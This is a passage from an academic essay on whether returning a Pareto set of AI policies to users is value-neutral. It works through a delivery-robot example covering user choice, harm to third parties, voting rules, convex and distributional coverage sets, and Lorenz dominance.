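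### Influence and control

The defender can accept everything in the climate case and still deny that the IPCC made the decision. Governments that read its reports could choose between stricter and looser limits on warming, and between relying heavily on carbon removal and using less energy. If the range was not neutral, the researchers influenced the result to some degree, but they did not necessarily determine it. Even Brown allows that scientists can defer some value-laden decisions, and the trade-off among a few stated objectives may well be one of them.

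Democracy gives a reason to keep the influence small even if nobody can remove it. Roussos describes the worry behind many defences of neutral advice: voters choose politicians and can replace them, but they do not choose scientists, so scientists' values should not steer policy. On that reasoning, a developer who leaves the trade-off to a city council has done something worthwhile, even though she still makes other choices herself.

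An experiment could distinguish between the two views by having several developers each prepare a Pareto set for the same group of users. If the results depend mainly on who selects, the developers have deferred most of the value choice, but if they depend mainly on who prepared the set, most of that choice was made during preparation. Listing upstream choices can't settle the question, because a long list doesn't show that any of them changed what people selected, and a single one could have changed every selection.

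Suppose one developer offers all four policies in the robot's Pareto set, while another trains no policy with a speed below 4 and so cannot offer E. A courier firm that puts 0.9 of the weight on speed picks A from either developer and gets a safety score of 1. A hospital that puts 0.9 on safety picks E from the first developer and scores 10, but the best it can get from the second is C, which scores 6. Replacing the courier with the hospital raises the safety score by 9 points with the first developer and 5 with the second. Replacing the first developer with the second lowers it by 4 points for the hospital and does not change it for the courier. The users still make most of the choice in this example, but the second developer's decision lowers only the hospital's score, which an average over users would not show.

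The radiotherapy study by Müller and colleagues came close to running half of this experiment, but because the planning templates also differed, its results cannot show how much of the difference between the plans came from the choosers. A full test would vary the chooser and the preparation separately. Its organisers would also have to decide which objectives, measures and policies to vary, and a narrow range would understate the developers' influence.

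A simpler test is to add the missing option and see whether anyone chooses it. Researchers have begun to write a storyline without economic growth for use in the next IPCC assessment. If governments considered the resulting scenarios and rejected them all, the earlier omission would look less important. El Skaf himself observes that most elected politicians in rich countries favour growth, but adds that local officials and decision makers in poorer countries may disagree. A quick rejection would still be weak evidence. People tend to find a future implausible when nobody has studied it in detail, and researchers may have avoided this one because it seemed implausible.

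## The view that giving users the choice is a gain even if nothing is neutral

Some people accept that developers make value judgements long before anyone sees a Pareto set, but still want developers to return one. A developer who trains the robot's five policies and then installs B on every robot has made the same upstream choices as one who offers A, B, C and E, but she has also chosen the trade-off. On this view, she should leave the trade-off to users, even though she cannot avoid making the earlier choices.

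Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* about language models that respond to a disputed question by setting out every reasonable answer. They concede that such pluralism "may never be completely neutral", but argue that it can be fairer than a single answer that the model happens to favour.

Supporters have several reasons for expecting a gain, and each reason fails under different conditions.

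### Local knowledge and differing values

The developer doesn't know where her robots will work. A courier firm might run one through an industrial estate at five in the morning, and a hospital might send one past patients on crutches. Even if both care equally about avoiding injuries, they may want different policies, and they know things about their own routes that the developer's trials didn't cover.

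Users also disagree about values. Sorensen and colleagues complain that developers usually fine-tune language models towards the average of many people's ratings, which treats disagreement as noise. The robot's table shows how averaging can leave some users worse off. Suppose a courier firm puts 0.9 of the weight on speed, a florist 0.5 and a hospital 0.1.

| User | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
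| Courier | 9.1 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Florist | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Hospital | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The best single policy is B, with an average utility of 6.5. If the users select for themselves, they pick A, B and E, and the average rises to 8.2. For any $n$ users with utility functions $u_i$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{P}\,u_i(P)\;\ge\;\max_{P}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(P)$$

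because each user's favourite policy is at least as good for her as the one that wins on average. Adding up different people's utilities is contentious, but the conclusion that nobody does worse doesn't depend on it. The gain disappears if everyone wants the same policy.

Sorensen and colleagues propose a test in which the tester asks an AI system to serve several utility functions in turn, scores each result with the function it was meant to serve, and adds the scores. The test adds up the same quantities as the left-hand side. With these three users, a robot that always runs B gets 19.5, and one that switches on request gets 24.7. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully adopt a perspective on request. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates this kind of pluralism with "user sovereignty", although a user can steer only towards what the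 developer allows.

Requests to language models often seem not to have the intended effect. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) found no existing benchmark for steering between values and adapted two datasets in which each question has several answers, each scored on every value. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), several ways of training a model towards one viewpoint make it worse at adopting others, though developers can reduce the loss. A developer who settles on one trade-off now may therefore make it harder to offer a choice later.

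*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a different fault in existing methods that adjust a model's internal activations. When a user asks for more weight on one value, these methods can strengthen the others too. If every request makes the model more opinionated about everything, the user's weights don't control the balance between values. Checking the model's answers may not reveal this. In one of the domains that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined, models reproduced an organisation's decisions with about equal accuracy but differed greatly in how closely they followed its policy in reaching them. A set of separately trained policies is safer in this respect, because the developer can test E before anyone selects it.

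Choosing also takes time and skill, and some users gain nothing from it. The florist would select B, which is the best single policy anyway, so any time it spends studying the table is wasted. The hospital gains 3.8 by selecting E instead of B, but if it confuses the two columns and selects A, it loses 3.4. A fixed B would serve the hospital better on average only if it made that mistake more than half the time. A developer can save the florist time by making B the default, but the hospital then benefits only if it consults the table.

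### Freedom apart from results

Someone might value the choice even if it makes no difference to the outcome. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses Amartya Sen's distinction between two aspects of freedom, the process by which a person comes to a choice and the opportunities open to her. His example is Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have barred women from civil engineering, which she preferred, a local chieftain may have pressured her, or an official may have made the choice for her. Foster argues that such interference can change our view of the outcome even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

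In the same way, a developer who installs B on the florist's robot gives the florist the policy the florist would have picked, but the florist has not decided anything. If the developer returns the Pareto set instead, she stops making that decision for the florist, though she can still remove options without saying so, as Jill's society did.

Economists have tried to measure how much freedom a set of options offers. The best-known result comes from *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2016; first appeared in 1990), which starts from three assumptions. Sets with only one option all offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

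These assumptions imply that the freedom a set offers depends only on how many options it contains. The sets {A} and {C} offer equal freedom, so {A, B} and {B, C} do too, because each adds B. Likewise, {B} and {E} offer equal freedom, so {B, C} and {C, E} do too. {A, B} therefore offers exactly as much freedom as {C, E}, and the same reasoning applies to any two sets of equal size. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call ranking sets by size "naive". It implies that dropping D reduces users' freedom, and that a developer could more than make up for the loss by adding nine policies almost identical to A.

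Sen's response was that the quality of the options must count as well. One measure that does this, which Foster calls effective freedom, considers every preference a person might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, for each of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other's. If the user always wants more speed and more safety, dropping D no longer reduces her freedom, and near copies of A add almost none. Dropping E does reduce it, because she might turn out to care mostly about safety. So on this measure, the Pareto set preserves all the freedom in the developer's original list.

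The measure cannot compare every pair of sets. For example, it doesn't rank {B} against {A, E}, because a user with strong views would want {A, E} and a user with balanced views would want {B}. Combining freedom with preferences in other ways is also difficult. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that information about preferences should supplement a ranking by freedom, and shows that the combined ranking is transitive only when the person already prefers whichever set offers more freedom. So there is no settled way to decide how much speed or safety a user's freedom is worth.

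These measures also leave out the person's ability to use her options. The blog post *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) recounts Côté's example of Regina and Willy, who have identical options. Regina resists temptation easily, but Willy's urges nearly always overcome his intentions. Côté concludes that Willy is less free because the options are less accessible to him. Similarly, a hospital with its own robotics engineer is better able to use the same four policies than a florist without one. Foster adds in a footnote that a larger set is an advantage only if the extra effort of deciding does not outweigh the benefit.

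### When the owner selects and pedestrians bear the loss

People's authority over their own affairs is a good reason to let them choose for themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them choose for others. Suppose the courier firm switches its robots from B to A. Speed rises from 8 to 10 and safety falls from 5 to 1. Under the firm's own weights, the overall score improves from 7.7 to 9.1. But the robots pass strangers on the pavement, and a pedestrian who cares only about safety is four points worse off.

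The developer has made no mathematical error, and her set contains E, the policy that this pedestrian would have picked, but the pedestrian doesn't get to pick. The inequality in favour of individual selection no longer applies, since it assumes that each person's utility depends only on the policy she selects. The firm could correctly reply that the table's safety column already takes pedestrians into account, but the firm gives that column a weight of 0.1.

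LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that one should always ask for whom a system is aligned, and what is sacrificed to align it. He distinguishes the developers and companies behind a system from the people it affects, and notes that a system can serve one group well while making the other worse off. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities that the software affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. Harland and colleagues' agent, which adjusts its policy when a user looks displeased, would not solve this problem if it watched only the robot's owner, because a contented owner would confirm that policy A was right.

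Supporters of user choice can reply that a developer who picks one policy also chooses for pedestrians, and she may be no kinder to them. If most of her customers are courier firms, she might install A herself, in which case letting users choose leaves pedestrians no worse off. Pedestrians lose four points of safety only if she would have picked B, so the fair comparison is between the people who might actually make the decision.

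A second reply is to limit the choice. If the city requires a safety score of at least 5, the firm cannot run A and selects B instead. If the city raises the minimum to 6, the firm selects C, so pedestrians gain one point of safety while the firm loses four points of speed. The city can use the table to see how much speed the firm would lose under each minimum before setting one.

Sorensen and colleagues also want users to customise language models only within bounds. They admit that someone has to decide which values users may steer towards, and that this decision may be subjective or arbitrary. If the developer sets the bounds alone, she keeps some of the authority she meant to give users.

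The autonomy argument applies fully when the person choosing bears most of the risk. A patient who accepts a lower chance of a cure in exchange for milder side effects is mostly risking her own health. Her doctor has good reason to check that she understands the scores, but much less reason to remove the option.

### Contesting a selection and assigning blame

People can object more effectively to a trade-off they can see. A pedestrians' group that has seen the table and the firm's selection can complain that the firm gave up four points of safety for two points of speed. If the developer had instead hidden a weight of 0.7 on speed in the robot's training, the group could complain only that the robots seemed reckless. Sorensen and colleagues likewise ask evaluators who combine several objectives to report the separate scores as well, so that others can propose a different trade-off.

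This argument holds only if the people affected by the choice see the table. If the firm chooses on a private dashboard, pedestrians are no better informed than before. For LaCroix, alignment therefore depends on ongoing institutional arrangements that let affected communities contest or change decisions.

A developer might also use the set to avoid blame. Suppose a robot running A injures someone. The firm says it picked a policy from the developer's list, and the developer says the firm could have picked E. Both are right, but the developer put A on the list, and she may be the only one who knows that she stopped training just before finding a policy as fast as A and much safer. Letting the firm choose may reduce her apparent responsibility more than her actual control. This gives developers an incentive to offer a set, but it doesn't follow that they commonly act on it.

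The sensible response is to hold each party responsible for what it controlled. The firm should answer for preferring A to B on the scores it received, and the developer for the accuracy of those scores, the policies she left out, and offering A at all. But an injured pedestrian may find it easier to deal with one developer who chose everything than with two companies that blame each other. Dividing the decision helps her only if a court or regulator can find out who decided what.

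### One publicly argued trade-off

If so much depends on people who don't make the selection, perhaps everyone concerned should decide together. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend drawing on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They begin with everyone a system will affect, including small children and animals, who might need others to represent them. They expect wider participation to be fairer, to win broader support and to make it less likely that something important is missed. The last point partly answers the argument from local knowledge, because a blind pedestrian knows things about the courier's route that the courier doesn't.

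Public decision-makers may also be easier to hold to account. If a city assembly chooses one policy for all delivery robots, it has to give its reasons once, in public, and residents know whom to lobby. If fifty firms each choose privately, residents have to discover and contest fifty choices.

But a collective decision isn't neutral either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

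| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is Z, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Because these preferences form a cycle, the method discards the narrowest majority, X over Y, and Y wins. Whoever picks the voting rule can therefore pick the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research showing that some existing alignment methods violate desirable aggregation rules under identifiable conditions.

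The robot's case is easier if every voter values the policies by a weighted sum of speed and safety. A voter's preference between any two policies then depends only on whether her weight on speed is above or below some cut-off. With an odd number of voters, the majority always agrees with the voter whose weight is in the middle, so there can be no cycle. If that weight is 0.5, B beats every other policy. Cycles can arise if the city adds a third objective, such as noise, or if voters use other utility functions.

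Voters also need alternatives to choose from, and Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what these should be when people make collective choices about AI. A Pareto set could supply them, but the assembly would then inherit the developer's upstream choices, just as a private user does.

*LEMUR* combines features of both approaches. It learns a separate reward model for each person, called a teacher, who compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. Although it aims to balance the teachers' preferences, it trains six policies that weight the teachers differently and lets each person choose from them, rather than settling on one compromise.

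*LEMUR*'s main test records the best result any of its six policies achieves for each of the two teachers, even if those results come from different policies. The delivery robot would therefore score 10 for a courier who cared only about speed and 10 for a hospital that cared only about safety, although no single policy achieves both. This is the right measure if the courier and the hospital each run their own robot, but it overstates what they would get from sharing one. It also favours *LEMUR* over some of the methods it outperformed, because those methods produced only one policy. The results are therefore weak evidence against agreeing on a compromise in advance.

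A separate test uses a formula to find the best shared policy, giving the worse-off teacher twice the weight of the better-off one. In a simulated running task, *LEMUR* scored 4,886 on this formula, and a rival that also kept six policies scored 3,313. With the delivery robot, the formula gives B 6, C 4.7, and A and E 4 each. A plain average also favours B. But if the developer returned only A, C and E, A and E would tie for first on the average, while a rule based only on the worse-off party's score would choose C. The choice of formula can therefore determine which policy wins, and *LEMUR*'s developers explicitly decline to say which trade-off is fair. In their only experiment with real people, two of the developers acted as the teachers, so the result shows that the method can work but is weak evidence of how strangers with conflicting interests would use it.

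A single public trade-off can also leave a user worse off when nobody else's interests are at stake. If the city requires every robot to run B, a hospital that uses one only in its own locked service corridors scores 5.3 instead of 9.1, and no pedestrian benefits. Letting users choose is easiest to defend in cases like this, where the user bears most of the consequences, wants something unusual and can understand the scores, and hardest to defend when an owner selects A for a crowded pavement.

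The city could combine the two systems by holding a public debate about the minimum safety score and letting each owner select any policy that meets it. With a minimum of 5, the courier would run B and the hospital would run E. The hospital would keep everything it gained from having a choice, the courier would lose 1.4 points of utility, and pedestrians would not have to face A. The city would still rely on the developer for the list of policies and their safety scores.

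## Which preferences a returned set can serve: Pareto, convex and other coverage sets

The developer keeps only the policies that somebody might rank first, so she needs some idea of the preferences people could have. A city that relies on her list therefore also relies on her assumptions about those preferences.

Hayes and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a coverage set. Let 𝒰 be a class of utility functions and Π the list of candidate policies. A set S of policies from the list covers 𝒰 if, for every utility function u in 𝒰, S contains a policy π such that

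$$u(\mathbf{V}(\pi)) \ge u(\mathbf{V}(\pi')) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \text{ in } \Pi$$

Anyone whose utility function is in 𝒰 is guaranteed to find a best policy in S, but others are not. If the developer rules out fewer preferences, she has to keep more policies.

### Users who always want more

As the earlier proof showed, the Pareto set covers everyone whose utility rises with every score. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) calls increasing utility a "natural assumption". This is hard to dispute once a number counts as a reward, since a reward is by definition something good. But the developer decided to count speed as a reward, and some of her users might not see it as one.

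For many quantities, the best level is in the middle. In the water-management example that Hayes and colleagues use, people on the shore of a lake want the water high enough for recreation and low enough to avoid floods. Suppose, similarly, that a nurse walks beside the delivery robot and a speed of 6 matches her pace. She gains one point of utility for each point of safety and loses two for each point of speed above or below 6. She values D at 4, C at 2, B at 1, E at 0 and A at −7, so she prefers D, the only policy that the developer discarded.

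The developer could replace the speed column with one for closeness to walking pace. D would then enter the Pareto set, but A and B would leave it. D is safer than A and closer to walking pace, and C is safer than B and equally close. The courier firm would lose the policy it wanted. If the developer kept the speed column and added the new one, no policy would dominate any other, and she would have to return all five.

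Users may also care about how the robot achieves its scores. Suppose B is safe because it sounds a siren that drives people off the pavement, while D slows down and lets them pass. Someone who thinks pedestrians have a right to walk there undisturbed might prefer D, even though B is faster and hurts fewer people. The developer could add a column for siren blasts if she thought of it, but the column would still present the siren as something to trade against speed. A person who believes in the right may refuse that trade, however much speed the siren gains.

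Deschamps and colleagues pointed out that maximising future reward fits consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. They mentioned some ways to build rule-based ethics into reinforcement learning, but knew of none that both took an explicitly moral perspective and handled several objectives.

### Whether the Pareto criterion is free of values

Economists apply the same test to people instead of objectives. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Economists have long disagreed about whether this test contains a value judgement.

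In *Pareto Optimality: Value Judgement or Analytical Tool?* (1976), the Dutch economist Pieter Hennipman held that using the concept of Pareto optimality need not involve a value judgement. On his view, an economist who reports that a tax leaves room for a Pareto improvement is describing the tax's effects. A reader can accept the description and still want to keep the tax.

Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that choosing by the Pareto criterion can conflict with individual liberty. In his example, a prudish man and a lewd man have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the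 lewd man reads it and the prude does not. Yet both men would prefer the prude to read it instead. The Pareto criterion therefore removes the only outcome that respects both men's right to choose their own reading.

In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), Philippe Mongin distinguished evaluative statements from value judgements. He rejected both the claim that economists should not evaluate anything and the claim that values pervade all of social science. But he concluded that evaluation extends further into economics than welfare economists usually allow.

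Under Hennipman's distinction, the nurse can agree that B scores higher than D on both measures, because that is a description. She can still object when the robot's developer deletes D, because deleting it makes sense only if nobody has a good reason to want it. If the developer left D in the table with a note that B dominates it, users who always prefer higher scores could ignore D and the nurse could pick it.

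### Hard choices inside the set

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a Pareto set does not show which choices within it are hard. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not tied. Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student had known exactly what each choice would achieve, he might have found neither better.

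An algorithm that computes a Pareto set treats such a pair the same way as a pair of equally good options or a pair with an obvious winner. Wang's example of an obvious winner is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If one objective is to prevent atrocities and another is to eat cake, each option is better on one objective, so both are in the Pareto set.

Wang accepts that engineers use Pareto sets to remove poor options, not to make the final decision. Bertsimas and colleagues, for example, simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel and compared them on total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance, among other outcomes. They left the choice among the undominated rules to policymakers, who can see that it is hard. A Pareto set's failure to show that a choice is hard matters more when an AI agent chooses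 from the set, because the agent typically applies a utility function, which always ranks one option higher or the two as equal.

A developer cannot determine which preferences a returned set must cover from records of customers' past choices. A traveller who books Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have come to prefer it while deciding, or may have picked it arbitrarily, and the booking looks the same in each case.

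Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. Suppose a user considers speed weights of 0.6 and 0.7 equally reasonable.

| Weight on speed | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

Both weightings put A above E, so that choice is easy. They disagree about A and B, and would still disagree if A's speed rose from 10 to 10.1. A and B are therefore not tied, and the choice between them is hard. The Pareto set contains all three policies and does not distinguish the easy choice from the hard one. Wang offers the scheme as a concept and has not tested it. Someone would also have to decide which weightings are reasonable, which is another assumption about users.

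### Users with a fixed rate of exchange

Many developers assume that users always want more of each objective, and also that a weighted sum with unknown weights describes each user's preferences. A set that contains a best policy for every choice of weights is called a convex coverage set.

For the robot, let w be the weight on speed, so that safety gets 1 − w. The four policies in the Pareto set then have these utilities:

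$$A: 1 + 9w \qquad B: 5 + 3w \qquad C: 6 - 2w \qquad E: 10 - 9w$$

A is at least as good as B when w is 2/3 or more, and B is at least as good as E when w is 5/12 or more. So A is best from 2/3 upwards, B between 5/12 and 2/3, and E below 5/12. C beats B only when w is below 1/5 and beats E only when w is above 4/7, so it is never best. The convex coverage set is therefore A, B and E.

C is missing because it lies below the straight line from B to E on a graph of speed against safety. At a speed of 4, the line passes through a safety score of about 7.9, and C scores only 6. Deschamps and colleagues draw a similar policy for a self-driving car that balances speed against comfort. No set of weights selects that policy, even though no other policy dominates it.

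Yet C is the right policy for a school that wants the fastest robot with a safety score of at least 6. If the school receives only A, B and E, it must run E, which is a quarter as fast. No weighted sum can represent this preference, because a weighted sum lets speed make up for lost safety at a fixed rate, and the school won't accept a score below 6 for any amount of speed.

A user who cannot settle on one set of weights may also want C. Suppose she thinks every weight on speed from 0.1 to 0.6 is reasonable, and prefers one policy to another only if it scores higher at all of them. Then she prefers no policy on the list to C. At a weight of 0.1, C scores 5.8, more than B's 5.3 or A's 1.9, and at 0.6 it scores 4.8, more than E's 4.6. The convex coverage set leaves C out because, at each weight, some other policy does better. She might accept that reason, since she would have a better option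 whichever weight she settled on. But she may never settle on one, and the developer has no evidence that she should.

The assumption that a weighted sum captures a user's preferences is sound for some users. Hayes and colleagues give the example of objectives that stand for goods traded on an open market, where a weighted sum adds up what the goods are worth. The objectives in Pathare and colleagues' truck study are all measured in money, so a large haulier might well care only about the total, but safety on a pavement has no market price.

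### Mixing policies

A developer who has dropped C can reply that the school doesn't need it. If the robot runs B on 80% of its trips and E on the other 20%, its average speed is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, and its average safety is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. On average it is as safe as C and much faster.

Hayes and colleagues cite a general result for developers who may choose at random among policies. For any policy in the Pareto set, such a developer can mix policies from a convex coverage set to match or beat its average score on every objective. The smaller set then serves every user whose utility rises with each average score, even if that utility is not a weighted sum of the scores.

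But suppose the school needs a safety score of at least 6 on every trip, and assume for now that each policy's scores don't vary between trips. The mixture misses the minimum whenever the robot runs B, which is 80% of the time. If the school's utility is the robot's speed on trips that meet the minimum and 0 on the rest, the mixture has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while C has a utility of 4 on every trip.

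The developer and the school are applying utility at different points. If **R** is the vector of total rewards from one run, they are computing

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$$

respectively. The developer averages the scores and then applies the utility function, which gives the utility of expected returns. Researchers call this criterion scalarised expected returns, or SER. The school applies the utility function to each run and then averages, which gives the expected utility of returns, or expected scalarised returns (ESR). By the first criterion the mixture beats C by 6.6 to 4, and by the second it loses by 0.2 to 4. The two criteria always agree if the utility function is a weighted sum.

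The right choice depends on what the user cares about. Rădulescu and colleagues imagine a commuter who can take a taxi, with a cost of 20 and a travel time of 10, or a train, with a cost of 5 and a travel time of 30. If she alternates, she averages a cost of 12.5 and a travel time of 20. Judging by these averages suits someone with a monthly budget who only needs to be on time on most days, but someone who can never be late needs a method that evaluates each day separately.

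Different people may need different criteria for judging the robot's policy. The courier firm makes thousands of deliveries, so it can reasonably care about average speed. A pedestrian may meet the robot only once, and if it runs into her, a good average across other people's encounters does not help her. A developer who averages outcomes before applying a utility function judges the policy by the firm's criterion.

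Hayes and colleagues raise other objections to mixing. They expect patients to object if a doctor picks their medicine at random, and they rule out any dam policy that might open the gates and drain the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes.

A robot that switched policies during each trip might avoid these objections. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck that must satisfy two large clients, where utility is the number of deliveries to whichever client gets fewer. A truck that serves only one client per run, even one picked at random each morning, leaves the other with nothing, but a truck that tracks its past deliveries can serve both in the same run. If the robot's scores add up steadily over a trip, it could likewise spend 80% of each trip under B and 20% under E, and every trip would score about 6.6 and 6. That would satisfy the school if it wants a minimum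 total for the trip, but not if it wants the same caution at every crossing.

So dropping C is harmless if users have a fixed rate of exchange, or if they care only about average scores and accept a mixture. It may also be harmless if the robot can mix policies within a single trip. Otherwise the school needs C.

### Users who care about individual runs

A policy's average scores also don't show how its scores vary from trip to trip. Suppose D scores exactly 6 for speed and 4 for safety on every trip. B always scores 8 for speed, and its safety score averages 5, with 5.5 on nine trips in ten and 0.5 on the other. A shop's utility for each trip is the robot's speed score, minus 50 if the safety score is below 3. Its expected utility is 6 from D and 8 − 5 = 3 from B. The shop therefore prefers D, but the Pareto set excludes D because B has higher average scores for both speed and safety.

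A Pareto set based on average scores can fail a user who always wants more of everything. The shop always wants more speed and more safety, so it seems to meet the proof's condition, but the proof is about the utility of each policy's average scores, and the shop cares about the score on each trip.

Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, give a medical example. A patient wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, and values it at the product of its two scores. One treatment has an equal chance of scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it averages (0.5, 0.5). Another always scores (0.45, 0.45). The first treatment has better averages, so the Pareto set excludes the second. But the product of the first treatment's scores is always 0, while the second's is always 0.2025. The patient will probably have the treatment only once, so she prefers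 the excluded treatment.

In 2021 Hayes and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for the expected utility of returns. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, from the same year, proposes one based on stochastic dominance, a common way to compare uncertain prospects in finance and economics. In the paper's definition, X dominates Y if, for every threshold, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it.

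Röpke and colleagues adapt the idea to several objectives. For any pair of thresholds a and b, they compare the probabilities that a run of each policy ends at or below both:

$$P(R_1 \le a \text{ and } R_2 \le b)$$

Policy X distributionally dominates policy Y if this probability is never higher for X than for Y at any thresholds, and if X is strictly better in the same sense on at least one objective taken alone. The policies that no other policy dominates in this way form the distributional undominated set, which contains the whole Pareto set and sometimes other policies. It keeps the patient's second treatment, because the first has a 50% chance of zero effectiveness and the second has no chance of it. It also keeps D for the shop, because only B ever scores as low as 0.5 on safety.

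Since this set can be large, they also define a convex version, which removes any policy that a mixture of others distributionally dominates. If each policy's scores don't vary from trip to trip, C remains in the convex version, because a mixture of B and E is less safe than C whenever it runs B and slower than C whenever it runs E.

Both sets come with a guarantee for a particular kind of user. Röpke and colleagues prove their result for two objectives and an increasing utility function that satisfies

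$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} \le 0$$

Users are called multivariate risk-averse if an extra point on one objective is worth no more to them when the other score is high than when it is low. Suppose they are offered two gambles. The first gives an equal chance of two good scores or two bad ones. The second always gives one good score and one bad, with each objective equally likely to get the good one. These users prefer the second gamble or are indifferent, since it rules out the worst outcome.

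The shop satisfies the condition, because an extra point of speed is worth the same to it on safe trips and dangerous ones. The patient doesn't, because comfort is worth more to her the better the treatment works, and the derivative of her product utility is 1. The set contains her favourite in the example, but with other treatments it might not. Suppose one treatment has an equal chance of (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), and another has an equal chance of (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first distributionally dominates the second, so the set drops the second, even though the first always gives her a product of 0 and the second gives her 0.5 on average.

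The school is also outside the guarantee, because it values speed only when the trip is safe. Many people want several things together, and this condition excludes them. A developer who wants to serve them needs either a weaker rule for discarding policies or a way to ask what they want.

### Users who treat the objectives as equals

Some developers narrow the set for fairness. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) plan transport networks for Xi'an and Amsterdam, where each objective can measure how well the network serves one group of residents. They want to leave out networks that serve one group very well and ignore the rest, even though such networks may be in the Pareto set.

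Their method uses Lorenz dominance, which economists developed to compare income distributions. It sorts a policy's scores from lowest to highest and replaces each one with the running total. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its list of running totals Pareto-dominates the other's. Under this rule, transfers from the better-off to the worse-off count as improvements. If a network scores 8 for one group and 0 for another, moving three points to the second group gives (5, 3). The running totals improve from (0, 8) to (3, 8), although the overall total is still 8.

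Here is the same calculation for the robot.

| Policy | Scores, lowest first | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 1, 11 |
| B | 5, 8 | 5, 13 |
| C | 4, 6 | 4, 10 |
| D | 4, 6 | 4, 10 |
| E | 1, 10 | 1, 11 |

B has the highest figure in both positions, so it dominates all the others, and the developer returns only B. The courier firm loses A, the school loses C and the hospital loses E.

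Sorting the scores treats a point of speed and a point of safety as interchangeable, which is itself a preference, although Michailidis and colleagues say that the approach doesn't require anyone to state preferences in advance. It does require less than exact weights do. Which policies survive also depends on the scale. If the developer had scored safety out of 100 instead of 10, the running totals would be (10, 20) for A, (8, 58) for B, (4, 64) for C and (1, 101) for E. None of these dominates another, so all four policies would survive.

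Lorenz dominance makes more sense when each score belongs to a person or group, as in the transport networks. Hayes and colleagues warn that objectives are not agents, and that there is no special reason to apply a method designed to balance people's interests to one person's trade-offs. A hospital that prefers safety to speed, for example, has no duty to treat the two objectives fairly. Even among groups, treating scores equally may be wrong. One district may have a hundred times as many residents as another, or depend more on buses because few people there own cars, and the sorted list doesn't show which district got which score.

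Michailidis and colleagues make the rule adjustable by adding a setting λ between 0 and 1. They multiply the sorted scores by λ and the running totals by 1 − λ, add the two lists, and check the results for Pareto dominance. At λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance, and raising λ never removes a policy. In the robot example, only B remains when λ is 0.5 or lower, and A, B and E remain when it is higher. The developer or the city can choose how strict to be.

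However, no setting brings back C. Even at 1, the method compares the sorted scores, and B's (5, 8) beats C's (4, 6) in both places. B is less safe than C, but the method ignores this because it compares B's safety score of 5 with C's speed score of 4. A school that wants a minimum level of safety cannot use a rule that ignores which score measures safety.

### What recent methods assume

Researchers often state some of these assumptions. Teoh and colleagues write that methods usually assume increasing utility and commonly use weighted sums, and they define both expectation criteria. Röpke and colleagues stress that the ordinary Pareto set applies when utility is computed from expected returns, and they specify which kind of user their own guarantee covers. Michailidis and colleagues say their fairness rule treats all objectives as equally important, and that many other methods assume weighted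 sums because this makes larger problems manageable.

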